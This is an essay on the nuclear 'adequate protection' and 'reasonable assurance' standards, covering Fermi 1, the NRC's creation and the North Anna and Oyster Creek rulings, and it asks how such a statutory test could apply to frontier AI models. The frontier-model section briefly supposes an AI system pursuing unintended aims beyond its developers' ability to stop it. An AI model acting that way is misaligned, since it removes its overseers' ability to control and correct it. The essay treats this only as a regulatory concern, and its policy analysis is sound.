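# Adequate Protection as a Statutory Safety Standard for Frontier AI

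## What a safety standard in a statute does

A safety standard in a statute is the legal test that a dangerous activity must pass before the government allows it. Congress wrote one for nuclear power into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the Act, a regulator may license a reactor to run only after finding that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress neither defined the phrase nor put a number on it, but regulators and courts have worked with it for some seventy years. Lawmakers now have a similar problem with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They may want a legal test of safety before anyone can quantify how dangerous such a model is. Whether the nuclear standard would help them depends on how it works in nuclear regulation.

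### From the statute to the courtroom

For nuclear reactors, Congress writes a safety test into a statute and gives it to an agency to apply. The agency then writes regulations that tell applicants in more detail what they have to show. *Governing Legislation*, a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), today's reactor regulator, describes the agency's power to set whatever standards it "may deem necessary or desirable" to protect health and safety. A company applies for a licence, which the agency can grant, grant with conditions or refuse. People who object can often get a hearing, and after that they can take the agency to federal court. The judges review whether the agency followed the statute and its own regulations and had evidence for its findings, but they don't decide for themselves whether the plant is safe.

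The first licensing dispute under the 1954 Act went through all of these stages. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities, asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, for permission to build the fast breeder reactor later named Fermi 1 on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The design was new, and much of the safety data did not yet exist. An AEC regulation let the agency issue a provisional construction permit on incomplete information if it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at that site "without undue risk". The agency could leave the final safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. The AEC issued the permit in August 1956. Three labour unions objected, and the AEC held hearings and stood by its decision. In 1960 a federal appeals court overturned it,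 ruling that the full safety finding had to come before construction.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Everyone agreed that the AEC had to find "adequate protection" before the reactor ran, but they disputed whether it had to do so earlier. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that Congress had set up a step-by-step procedure and that the AEC could postpone its definitive finding until the last step. He reasoned that reactors were changing fast and that engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked unsolvable at the start.

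The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) describes a second route, the combined licence, available since the late 1980s. It lets a company build and operate a reactor, but the company must pass specified inspections and tests before loading fuel. On either route, objectors go first to a panel of administrative judges inside the NRC, then to the commissioners, and possibly to a court of appeals.

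### Standards and rules

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what is allowed. A limit on the radiation dose a nuclear plant may give a member of the public is a rule, because once the dose has been measured, it only has to be compared with the limit. "Adequate protection" is a standard. It states a goal, and someone has to judge from the facts of each plant whether the plant meets it.

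Detailed rules are easier to obey and enforce than a broad standard, but they can become outdated as technology changes. The NRC wrote its detailed requirements for light water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant, and the National Academies point out that some of them may not suit designs that use molten salt or liquid sodium. For example, existing light water plants must have a massive reinforced-concrete containment, but some developers argue that the NRC should relax this requirement for their reactors because they could release so little radioactive material. When the National Academies wrote, developers whose designs did not fit the requirements had to ask for exemptions, and the NRC was drafting new requirements to cover every reactor technology. The statutory standard did not have to change, because "adequate protection" does not refer to water or concrete. Its drawback is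 that an applicant may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an application without knowing which features the NRC will accept.

Setting a numerical limit doesn't end disputes about safety either. According to the NRC's *Our History*, federal radiation limits combined the available science with the judgement of leading authorities, and people kept disputing them because nobody had settled how harmful low doses are. A rule with a number still requires the agency to use judgement, but when it picks the figure rather than at licensing, as under a standard. Nuclear law uses both a standard and rules. Congress put the standard in the statute, and the agency writes rules under it that it can revise without going back to Congress.

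### Four questions

The drafters of a safety standard must decide four things: how safe the activity must be, how sure the regulator must be that it is that safe, who must prove it, and what else the regulator may consider. A legislature can be strict on one and lax on another, so a law that looks demanding may require very little when all four are considered together.

In nuclear law, the required level of safety is adequate protection, and the required degree of confidence is reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty. The two phrases appear together so often that readers treat them as one. The Act's provision on temporary operating licences, for example, requires the NRC to find reasonable assurance that operation "will provide adequate protection". But the degree of confidence can change on its own. In the Fermi 1 case, the AEC stated that it would want a higher degree of reasonable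 assurance for an operating licence than it had accepted for the construction permit, although the level of safety required of the finished plant was the same at both stages.

The applicant bears the burden of proof. Under section 182(a) of the Act (*License applications* in the U.S. Code), the company supplies the technical specifications and whatever else the regulator needs to make its finding. Since the licence depends on a positive finding, missing evidence counts against the company. Oklo, a developer of very small reactors, filed an application with a simpler safety analysis than the one the industry had worked out for new designs. The National Academies recount that the NRC was prepared to evaluate it, but ended the review because Oklo had not adequately answered its requests for information. The NRC did not have to show that the reactor was dangerous, and Oklo was free to apply again.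 Congress could instead have let reactors run until the government proved a hazard. When both sides know little about a new technology, the burden of proof may settle more cases than the wording of the safety level does.

A statutory safety standard can also bar officials from weighing considerations other than safety, such as the price of the precautions, the value of the electricity, jobs, and money already spent. The unions in the Fermi 1 case feared that the AEC would never refuse an operating licence to a company that had spent a fortune on a finished reactor. The company and the government conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider that investment, and Brennan accepted this. Courts have since held that cost may not enter into setting the level of adequate protection. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, expected the money to count in practice. "No agency wants to be the architect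 of a 'white elephant'", he wrote. Officials may still be influenced by a consideration that Congress has forbidden them to weigh, especially if their agency's job includes getting reactors built.

### The agency that did both jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted atomic energy, wrote the safety regulations for it, and developed and tested nuclear weapons. Congress listed among the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 a program to encourage "widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy", as far as defence and public safety allowed. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history of the period, the AEC gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion.

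Fermi 1 made the conflict public. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) recounts that the AEC's own expert committee reported "insufficient information" to assure that the reactor could run at the site without public hazard. The AEC kept the report from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the licence application was still under review. The congressional committee's staff then suggested three reforms: public hearings, public safety reports, and a separation of the agency's two jobs. Congress adopted the first two in 1957. Separation was delayed because the staff, and in 1961 the AEC, thought it premature for so young an industry.

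By 1973 the AEC's director of regulation, L. Manning Muntzing, was telling Congress that it was time to separate regulation from promotion, and both supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 and that the NRC opened on 19 January 1975. The AEC's promotional and weapons work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

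Congress gave the test to a new agency, the NRC, without changing its wording. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code list no change to section 182 in 1974. An agency with a stake in the industry's growth and an agency without one have therefore both applied the same standard, "adequate protection." Separating regulation from promotion did not by itself make reactors safe. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

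People who want AI safety regulation kept apart from AI promotion look to 1974 because they can easily imagine the same conflict arising again. If an agency had to both speed the spread of AI and hold back unsafe models, every release it delayed would set back the first goal. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* makes a similar argument about the reactors meant to power AI data centres. It warns that recent executive orders, which shift significant licensing authority to the Department of Energy, could recreate the AEC's conflict of interest.

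In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw a different lesson from the same history. They credit the 1954 framework, which made the AEC the single federal regulator, with letting American industry innovate safely, and they want central AI rules that encourage commercial development. Their point about a single regulator is fair, but the history is a poor argument for having one agency both promote and regulate an industry, since Congress tried that for twenty years and then abolished the agency. The old reason for waiting to separate the two roles, that the industry was too young, also fits AI poorly. Congress had to coax utilities into nuclear power with cost-sharing and limits on liability, whereas private companies already lead the development of AI.

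### Frontier models and the nuclear analogy

Frontier models learn from very large collections of data and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. Laws often identify them by the amount of computing used in training, with the threshold at 10^26 operations. One fear is that somebody will use such a model to cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Another is that a very capable system will pursue aims its developers did not intend, and that the developers will be unable to stop it. As of December 2026, no US federal statute sets a level of safety that a frontier model must reach.

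An existing agency could not easily fill the gap. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that a regulator would need new legislation before it could approve or refuse AI models, largely because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great national importance. They offer the NRC as one example for such a law to follow, citing its separate permits for construction and operation and its requirement to build in features that prevent accidents. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) judged that licensing could overburden developers of the models of that time but might become warranted for more dangerous ones. They considered licences for development as well as release, since somebody could steal or leak a model before its release. A similar question of timing divided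 the Supreme Court in 1961.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain. Most deal with the atomic bomb, strategic rivalry, arms control or international bodies. Domestic safety regulation is a relatively new category, and Hatz cites about seven works on it. Recommendations in these works include a single outside oversight body with technical expertise, incident reporting, and liability rules backed by insurance.

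Hatz's review never uses the phrase "adequate protection", though some of the works it covers may discuss it. The review reports which nuclear institutions researchers admire, but not what legal test those institutions apply. The closest idea in it is a proposal by Wasil and colleagues for "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. Like nuclear law, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also assumes that someone can set the thresholds, whereas the Atomic Energy Act has gone without one since 1954.

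## Adequate protection as the required level of safety

Congress set the adequate protection standard in section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers licence applications. The section requires a company to supply the information the regulator needs to find that its use of nuclear material "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". A reactor may not run unless the regulator makes that finding.

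In section 103(d), on commercial licences, the U.S. Congress forbade the agency to license anyone if, "in the opinion of the Commission", doing so would be "inimical" (harmful) to the nation's defence or to public health and safety. This prohibition comes straight after a ban on foreign-controlled applicants and refers to the person who would hold the licence, so it can exclude an unsuitable company as well as an unsuitable design. It is weaker than section 182(a) in one respect. The agency must conclude that granting a licence would do harm before it can refuse one under section 103(d), whereas section 182(a) requires it to conclude that the plant will protect the public before it can grant one. If the agency knows too little about a reactor to reach either conclusion, only section 182(a) prevents it from granting the licence.

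Section 161 lists the agency's general powers. The agency may set standards for nuclear materials, and for the design, location and operation of plants, in order "to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property". The word "adequate" does not appear in these powers. Because the agency may minimise danger, it can keep asking for improvements long after a plant is safe enough to license, but these powers do not oblige it to.

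### The floor and the zone above it

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit interpreted these provisions together to decide whether the NRC could weigh cost when ordering changes to existing plants. Judge Mikva found a "two-tier structure" in the Act. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to determine which precautions adequate protection requires and to impose them on every plant. Section 161 allows the NRC to demand more. Mikva reasoned that Congress must have meant section 161 to add something, and because section 182(a) already required adequate protection, the extra power could only be a power to go beyond it. He held that the NRC could consider cost when requiring this "extra-adequate" protection, but not when setting or enforcing the level of adequate protection.

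The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that brought the case, denied that the upper zone existed, arguing that the NRC could cite no legislative history or earlier case that mentioned a second standard. Judge Williams agreed with Mikva that the NRC could go beyond the floor, but remarked in a footnote that it would have been more conventional to find both levels in section 182(a) and to treat section 161 as a power to write the regulations. The two tiers are therefore the judges' reconstruction of a statute that never uses the words "floor" or "zone".

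The NRC's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident, which Commissioner William Ostendorff (2016) recounted in *The NRC's Post-Fukushima Actions as a Case Study for Regulatory Decision-Making*, shows how the division works in practice. In 2012 the NRC decided that adequate protection required reliable hardened vents at American boiling water reactors with two types of containment. Operators use these vents to relieve pressure inside the containment. The staff then studied whether the vents should also work during a severe accident, and concluded that this would bring a substantial safety benefit worth its cost. In 2013 the Commission replaced the first order with one that required the more capable vents. The vent requirement thus rested partly on adequate protection and partly on a comparison of benefit and cost. The Commission rejected another proposal, which would have made written guidelines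 for managing severe accidents compulsory. The staff had found only a small safety benefit, and the Commission decided that it did not justify the cost.

For some reactors, Congress limited the agency's room to require precautions beyond adequate protection. In section 104, it told the agency to impose on research reactors only the minimum regulation needed to meet its obligations under the Act, which include protecting public health and safety. Fermi 1 came under a similar clause for developmental power reactors. Neither clause lowered the standard of adequate protection.

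### How much risk the floor allows

Adequate protection allows some risk. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the required level "almost certainly will not" be zero risk, citing its own decisions from 1976 and 1984. It also drew on a 1980 Supreme Court decision that distinguished "safe" from "risk-free" under another public-safety statute. Driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe. On that reasoning, an activity is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk of harm.

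The NRC decides what level of safety counts as adequate protection. Mikva called adequate protection "not a self-defining concept" and said the agency must decide which safety measures the standard requires, and then check whether a particular plant has them. In its rules and decisions, the agency often writes "no undue risk" instead, and it treats the two phrases as interchangeable.

The judgement of adequate protection depends on how dangerous a plant is, not how useful it is. In a 1973 decision on the Maine Yankee plant, which the D.C. Circuit quoted at length, the AEC rejected a request to weigh a reactor's risks against its benefits. It reasoned that a plant "is no safer because it is needed", and no more dangerous because the public could do without it. The required level of safety is therefore the same whether electricity is scarce or plentiful. Congress addressed usefulness separately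 in section 103(b), which requires a commercial applicant's activities to serve a useful purpose proportionate to the amount of nuclear material they will use.

The same standard applies to reactors near cities. In the Fermi 1 case, the appeals court held that the AEC needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor close to a large population, but the U.S. Supreme Court found no basis for this requirement in the statute or the regulations. The number of people nearby still matters a great deal because it affects how much harm an accident could do, but the agency considers it along with everything else about the reactor and the site.

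Jamali (2015), a former technical adviser at the Department of Energy, wrote about how the department should define the term for its own nuclear facilities. The article sets out five principles that Ostendorff had drawn from the Act and the court cases. The NRC has extremely broad authority under the standard and significant discretion in deciding whether a plant meets it. It can decide case by case, it need not demand zero risk, and the matter must relate to radiological hazards. Numerical estimates of risk inform these decisions, but the commissioners also consider the uncertainties in them, the agency's precedents, the side effects of a new requirement and common sense. Much of this is engineering judgement, and two competent engineers could disagree about whether a backup system at the same plant is reliable enough.

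Adequate protection, then, is close to "safe" as the Supreme Court used the word in 1980. It does not mean "risk-free", a standard no operating reactor could meet. It also differs from "as safe as feasible". Feasibility depends on what engineers can do at an acceptable cost, so each practical new safety device raises the requirement under a feasibility test. The AEC observed in 1970 that such devices were appearing continually. Under the adequate-protection standard, a plant that is already safe enough need not install a device merely because it exists. Conversely, a reactor with every safeguard that engineers know how to build might still be too dangerous. It would pass a feasibility test, but the NRC could not license it.

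American nuclear regulation has used both tests together. The NRC has set fixed limits on radiation doses and also required plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). For workers, draft principles in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers 1999), a paper by the head of the NRC's staff, put adequate protection first, regardless of cost, followed by further reductions under ALARA. The agency has since proposed to remove the ALARA requirements and keep the dose limits. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, its chairman, Ho Nieh, objects to an open-ended expectation that operators should always reduce exposure further, and argues that subjective expectations leave people unsure what counts as sufficient protection. His objection is to what operators must do below the dose limits, but some of it could also apply to the standard in section 182(a),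 which is open-ended too.

A finding of adequate protection does not settle every legal question about a plant's risks either. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the NRC could not skip further consideration under the National Environmental Policy Act just because it had found that a Pennsylvania reactor met the standard.

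### Building first and proving safety later

Justice Douglas, whom Justice Black joined in dissent in the Fermi 1 case, thought that the standard would lose its force if the AEC applied it only after construction, because once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He pointed to the AEC's own concession that nobody had "positively established" that a reactor of this kind could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant quantities of radioactive material. The agency had found only reasonable assurance that research would show, before startup, "whether or not" it could. Douglas objected that this left safety to conjecture, and he called the majority's reading of the Act "a light-hearted approach" to the most dangerous process that people had ever conceived.

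The two sides also disagreed about what Congress intended in 1954. Senator Humphrey had foreseen the same pressure and proposed an amendment to prevent the agency from issuing a construction permit until it had completed the procedures for a licence. He withdrew it after Senator Hickenlooper, the bill's manager, assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Douglas took this assurance to mean that the safety finding had to come before construction. Justice Brennan, for the majority, thought the senators had been discussing hearings and court review, not the content of the finding. He had good evidence for his view, because industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company might build a reactor and then fail to get permission to run it, and Congress had left the bill as it was.

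Brennan also pointed to the safety checks that remained. The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety would have to investigate and report publicly, and the unions could contest the operating licence. Even with a licence, Fermi 1 could reach full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each stage.

In 1974, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Douglas repeated his passage about momentum and cited a study that described the conversion of nuclear plants' construction permits into operating licences as "automatic". He had predicted this, though it has more than one possible explanation. The agency may have been reluctant to waste a finished plant, or applicants may have fixed whatever it objected to before it had to refuse. The combined licence of the late 1980s addresses part of his objection, because the NRC reviews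 the plant's safety before the company builds it.

### The presumption of compliance

The NRC presumes that a plant that meets its regulations provides adequate protection, so it does not work out from first principles what adequate protection requires each time a company applies. Travers attributes this approach to the Maine Yankee decision. *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a law journal article, explains that both the agency and the courts accept compliance as sufficient unless someone can demonstrate circumstances that cast doubt on this. Once an applicant has shown compliance, opponents therefore have to give a reason why the regulations are not enough for that plant.

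The regulations allow for that argument. Under the NRC's *Common standards* (2014), the agency looks for reasonable assurance that the applicant will comply with the regulations and that the health and safety of the public "will not be endangered". The second condition would be unnecessary if compliance were always enough.

For many years the presumption rested on the engineers' confidence in their own rules. Most of these rules were deterministic, meaning that they required particular equipment and safety margins without calculating the likelihood of an accident. When the agency licensed the existing plants, it did not have a risk study of each one to show whether compliance kept the danger low. Jamali concludes from later studies that the presumption was sound, because they estimated that operating plants posed very little risk to the public. He adds that this may not hold for every plant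 at all times.

Failing to meet a requirement does not prove that a plant lacks adequate protection. Travers suggested that the NRC might define a "zone of presumptive adequate protection" using criteria, some perhaps numerical. The agency would presume that a plant meeting the criteria was safe enough. It would look more closely at a plant that missed one, and might still find it safe enough. Jamali proposed something similar for the Department of Energy, which would start from compliance and turn to risk calculations when a facility fell short of a requirement or its circumstances differed from those the rule was written for.

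New information can also upset the presumption after the NRC has granted a licence. Section 182(a) lets the agency demand further written statements from a licence holder at any time before the licence expires, to help it decide whether to modify or revoke the licence. NRC regulations require the company to submit these statements under oath. Section 183(d) in the U.S. Code also makes every licence subject to the agency's valid rules, so a company cannot count on the requirements staying the same as when it got its licence.

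The presumption is only as good as the knowledge behind the rules, as the Fukushima vents illustrate. American plants had been running with valid licences, and their equipment was the same after the accident in Japan as before it. But the NRC had learned more about how such plants could fail, and it decided that adequate protection required something that its existing requirements had not secured.

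New knowledge can justify looser rules as well. The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) quotes NRC Commissioner Weaver, whom the Senate confirmed in December 2025, as saying that fifty years of better tools allow the agency to remove some conservative requirements and still keep "a reasonable assurance of protection". He may be right about particular requirements, but evidence that a precaution is unnecessary is harder to recognise than evidence that one was missing, because when no accident happens, the precaution may have prevented one or an accident may have been unlikely anyway.

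### Whether the standard has any content

If neither Congress nor the courts have defined adequate protection, it may mean whatever the NRC says it means. This objection has considerable support. Jamali, who is not hostile to the standard, calls it "subjective but mandatory" and thinks that Congress, the courts and the agency left it undefined on purpose. In 1990 the Commission told its staff it saw no need for a generic definition. In 1999 Travers reported that several outside groups were asking for one. Critics at congressional hearings in July 1998 had said that the agency's safety decisions were inconsistent and hard to follow, and government auditors and a Washington think tank had made similar criticisms.

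The presumption of compliance can make the problem worse. The NRC writes the rules, presumes that they are sufficient, and then hears complaints that they are not. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, a former staff member describes files on hundreds of cases that the group took up with the NRC. In some of them, including a November 1977 petition, the group argued that the regulations themselves fell short of adequate protection. To grant such a petition, the NRC would have to admit that its own rules had left the public underprotected.

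The reply to the objection is that outsiders can enforce limits on the agency's discretion, including the agency's own rules. In *Nader v. NRC*, a case about a demand to shut down reactors, the D.C. Circuit (1975) acknowledged that an agency must obey its regulations as well as its statute. The regulation at issue required "abundant" emergency cooling of the reactor core. That word is vague too, but it narrows the dispute to whether a particular system can deliver enough water to a particular core. Many other NRC rules are more specific, and a plant's owner or its opponents can hold the agency to them until it changes them.

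Precedent limits the agency as well. In 1979 the NRC's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, advised the commissioners that they would have to overturn the Maine Yankee decision if they wanted to balance safety against economic costs or the need for power. They could have tried, but they would have had to do so openly and give reasons that a court could review.

The agency also has to explain itself in writing. Under section 182(b), an advisory committee of experts must review each application to build or operate a power reactor and publish its report, apart from any classified material. NRC commissioners vote in writing and give their reasons, and the agency publishes the votes. Ostendorff counted twenty-five of his own such votes on the response to Fukushima, and about 300 public meetings on the subject. These records let a later applicant, opponent or judge ask why the NRC treated two similar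 plants differently, though they do not make a decision correct.

The 1987 case supports both sides. The NRC had written a rule about changes to existing plants that would have let cost influence the minimum level of safety it required. The D.C. Circuit called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the agency had made it so deliberately. An agency can evidently be tempted to exploit an undefined standard. But the court struck the rule down, which it could not have done if adequate protection meant whatever the NRC said. The agency then clarified the rule, and the same court upheld the new version, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

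The reply is more convincing about how the NRC must decide than about how much risk it may accept. A court can overrule an agency that weighs a forbidden factor, breaks its own rules or lacks evidence for its findings. It is much less likely to overrule commissioners who follow the proper procedure and accept somewhat more risk than their predecessors did. The objection is therefore largely right about the level of risk, and the public's protection depends on who the commissioners are and how well they understand the technology.

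The standard also took time to acquire its present content. By 1961 the AEC had granted provisional construction permits for only nine developmental power reactors. It had few precedents to follow and little operating experience to base rules on. A regulator that applied "adequate protection" to frontier AI models would start in a similar position, and in its early years the objection would be stronger than it is against the NRC today.

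## Reasonable assurance as the required degree of confidence

Before it licenses a reactor, the NRC has to decide how sure it must be that the plant is safe enough, which is a separate question from how safe the plant must be. Suppose engineers estimate the same small accident risk for two reactors. The first estimate rests on decades of operation, and the second on a computer model that nobody has checked against an experiment. If both estimates are right, the plants are equally safe, but a careful regulator would license only the first.

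Section 182(a) requires a finding that the plant "will provide" adequate protection. This is a prediction, and nobody can be certain how a plant will behave over decades. The AEC and the NRC therefore took the section to require "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, and the Supreme Court accepted this in the Fermi 1 case. Congress has since used the phrase in *42 USC 2235*, under which the NRC issues a combined licence if it finds reasonable assurance that the company will build and run the plant as the licence and the Act require.

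### The licensing rules

Like the AEC rule used for Fermi 1, section 50.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the NRC issue a construction permit on incomplete information. The company must describe the design, identify any safety features that still need research, and commit to a research programme that could reasonably settle the open questions. The NRC must find reasonable assurance that the company will settle these questions by the latest date for completing construction in its application, in addition to making the finding about undue risk at the site. The permit doesn't approve the safety of any feature unless the company asks for that approval and the permit includes it.

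The company cannot operate the plant until it has submitted a complete final safety analysis report and the NRC has found that the final design gives reasonable assurance of safety. The AEC attached almost the same condition to Fermi 1, in an order quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960). *Issuance of operating license*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires reasonable assurance that the company can run the plant without endangering the public and will obey the regulations. The general standards in section 50.40 use similar words.

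The NRC needs "reasonable assurance" to issue either a construction permit or an operating licence, but it must be assured of different things at each stage. In issuing a construction permit, it is partly expressing confidence in a research programme, whereas for an operating licence it is judging a plant that already exists.

In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, a new set of rules that any type of reactor can use. Part 53 keeps the reasonable assurance finding (*10 C.F.R. § 53.1387*). On 16 July 2026 the agency also proposed its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), so the wording of the older rules may change. None of these licensing rules specifies how much assurance is reasonable. Hearings and courts have worked that out, mainly in two cases.

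### The fault at North Anna

An electric company in Virginia had started building two reactors at North Anna, and was seeking permits for two more, when geologists realised that a fracture in the excavated rock was a fault. The AEC ordered the company to justify continuing and held a twelve-day hearing. The main question was whether the fault was "capable", a regulatory term for a fault that might still move. A fault was capable if it had moved in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000, if instruments linked it to earthquakes strong enough to feel, or if it was connected to another capable fault.

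Van Pelt (1976) reviewed the evidence for the D.C. Circuit in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Investigators had dated the fault's last movement in three ways. First, the fault ran up through saprolite, a soft material that forms as rock weathers. Any movement would have damaged the saprolite, but investigators found no damage under the microscope, and the most cautious estimate of its age was more than 500,000 years. Second, a study of the soil above gave at least a million years. Third, crystals in cracks that cut across the fault were at least 250 million years old. The licensing board gave the soil study less weight because it thought that study the least reliable of the three. One geologist testifying for the opponents was unconvinced by the saprolite evidence, but he had based his view on studies in Vermont, which has no saprolite.

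The opponents argued that "reasonable assurance" meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal trials. Van Pelt disagreed because he thought so strict a standard would have been written into the regulations, and that it would burden applicants too heavily, given how precise seismic studies could be. He did not say what the right standard was. The licensing board had used "a clear preponderance of the evidence". The appeal board declined to choose a standard because the saprolite evidence would have satisfied any of them, and the court agreed. An applicant did not have to remove every reasonable doubt, but the case did not settle how much doubt could remain.

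### The corroded shell at Oyster Creek

The NRC's *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009) went further. AmerGen wanted to run its Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for another twenty years. In the 1980s, wet sand had corroded part of the steel shell around the plant's reactor. Workers had since removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy. Several citizens' groups doubted that AmerGen would measure the shell often enough to notice if it became too thin. They argued that reasonable assurance required 95% confidence that the steel would stay above the minimum thickness.

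The Commission disagreed, ruling that reasonable assurance does not equal a confidence level of 95% "or any other percent" but depends on sound technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations. AmerGen had to show by a preponderance of the evidence that it met the regulations. Witnesses for the company and the NRC staff had testified that no rule, engineering code or industry practice called for analysing the thickness measurements with 95% confidence intervals.

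The shell's safety margin and the standard of proof both protected the public. A preponderance of the evidence means "more likely than not", which would be a weak standard for a nuclear reactor if AmerGen had only needed to show that the shell would survive an accident. But the plant's licence required a safety factor of 2, so the shell had to withstand twice the stress it would experience if an earthquake struck while the reactor was shut down and the cavity above it was full of water. On the accepted calculation, a uniform thickness of 0.736 inch was enough. The thinnest area averaged 0.800 inch, and the licensing board cautiously assumed that the whole region was that thin, which left a margin of 0.064 inch. The shell would therefore still hold if the company's evidence was somewhat wrong.

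This works only if the margin is larger than the likely errors. One of the board's judges, Baratta, thought there was too little information to know the actual safety factor, though he agreed it was probably above 2. The Commission kept a licence condition requiring AmerGen to do a more detailed structural analysis, and told its staff to review the analysis more closely. During a shutdown in 2008, inspectors found a rust stain and a small blister in the epoxy. A video from 2006 turned out to show the same stain. AmerGen calculated that corrosion under the blister had removed only 0.0034 inch of steel.

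The NRC does use statistical confidence for some narrower questions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements* for Part 53 lets a plant omit one kind of alarm system if the plant shows, "at a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level", that its stored nuclear material cannot start a chain reaction. Engineers can calculate how close the material is to a chain reaction and estimate the error, but they have no similar formula for the safety of a whole plant.

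### Who has to persuade the regulator

The NRC's *Burden of proof* rule puts the burden on the applicant or whoever requests an order, unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. *Burden of proof* (2010), a Code of Federal Regulations rule for a narrower class of hearings, describes the burden as the "risk of non-persuasion". If the evidence on a disputed point is evenly balanced, the applicant loses.

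To raise the point in a hearing, however, opponents must first submit a specific claim on time and support it with facts or expert opinion. The Commission calls these requirements "deliberately strict". At Oyster Creek, the board divided the groups' main complaint into seven challenges and admitted one, on how often AmerGen would measure the shell.

The groups later tried to challenge the minimum thickness. Sandia National Laboratories, which the NRC had commissioned to check General Electric's 1991 calculations, had used a less favourable value for one factor. The groups argued that the minimum should therefore be about 0.844 inch, which the thinnest area would not have met. The board refused to hear the argument because General Electric's value was not new information. The Commission later pointed out that Sandia's study supported a safety factor of at least 2, so the groups may have been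 wrong. But the applicant never had to answer this argument at the hearing. A law that puts the burden of proof on AI developers would also have to settle who may raise doubts about a model, and by when.

### What counts as evidence

The Code of Federal Regulations specifies in some detail the evidence a company must provide for a new kind of reactor. The company must demonstrate how each safety feature performs, through analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination of these. It must also show that the features do not interfere with one another, and have enough data to check its analytical tools for normal operation, sudden changes and accidents. If it cannot provide this evidence, it can build and test a prototype, and the NRC may require extra precautions during the tests.

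The different kinds of evidence support one another. Engineers calculate the course of a reactor accident and check the calculation with smaller tests, because nobody tests a meltdown on a full-sized reactor. Operating history shows how often pumps and valves fail in ordinary use but is less informative about rare accidents. The evidence can also be limited to what people know at the time. In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that limiting evidence about a plant's radiation to present technology did not by itself make it insufficient.

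Quality assurance helps ensure that the plant workers build matches the design engineers analysed. Laboratory tests of a pump prove little about a plant if the builder installed a different pump. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A* therefore requires companies to build and test equipment to quality standards that match its importance to safety, and to keep records. Under another rule, applicants must consider keeping the people who check work independent of those who do it.

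When the applicant bears the burden of proof, it also controls much of the evidence, so the regulator needs some way to check that evidence. At North Anna, the licensing board found in a separate proceeding that the company had made several false statements about the fault, and fined it $60,000, though the company contested the decision.

### Safety cases, capability tests and audits

An AI developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants to offer a model to the public through its own servers, and its safety case includes the claim that the model will not give meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. The company could argue that the model lacks the knowledge and skill to help, or it could concede that the model has the ability but argue that safeguards will stop people from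 using that ability. Either argument breaks down into smaller claims, and the company has to provide evidence for each. To address the fear that the model might cause harm on its own initiative, the company would also need evidence about how the model behaves when it has the opportunity.

A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim. The safeguards argument, for instance, assumes that nobody steals the model and runs it without the safeguards, so the company also has to argue that its computer security is adequate. A safety case makes such assumptions visible, but it cannot address a hazard that nobody thought of, and a well-organised argument can look stronger than its evidence warrants.

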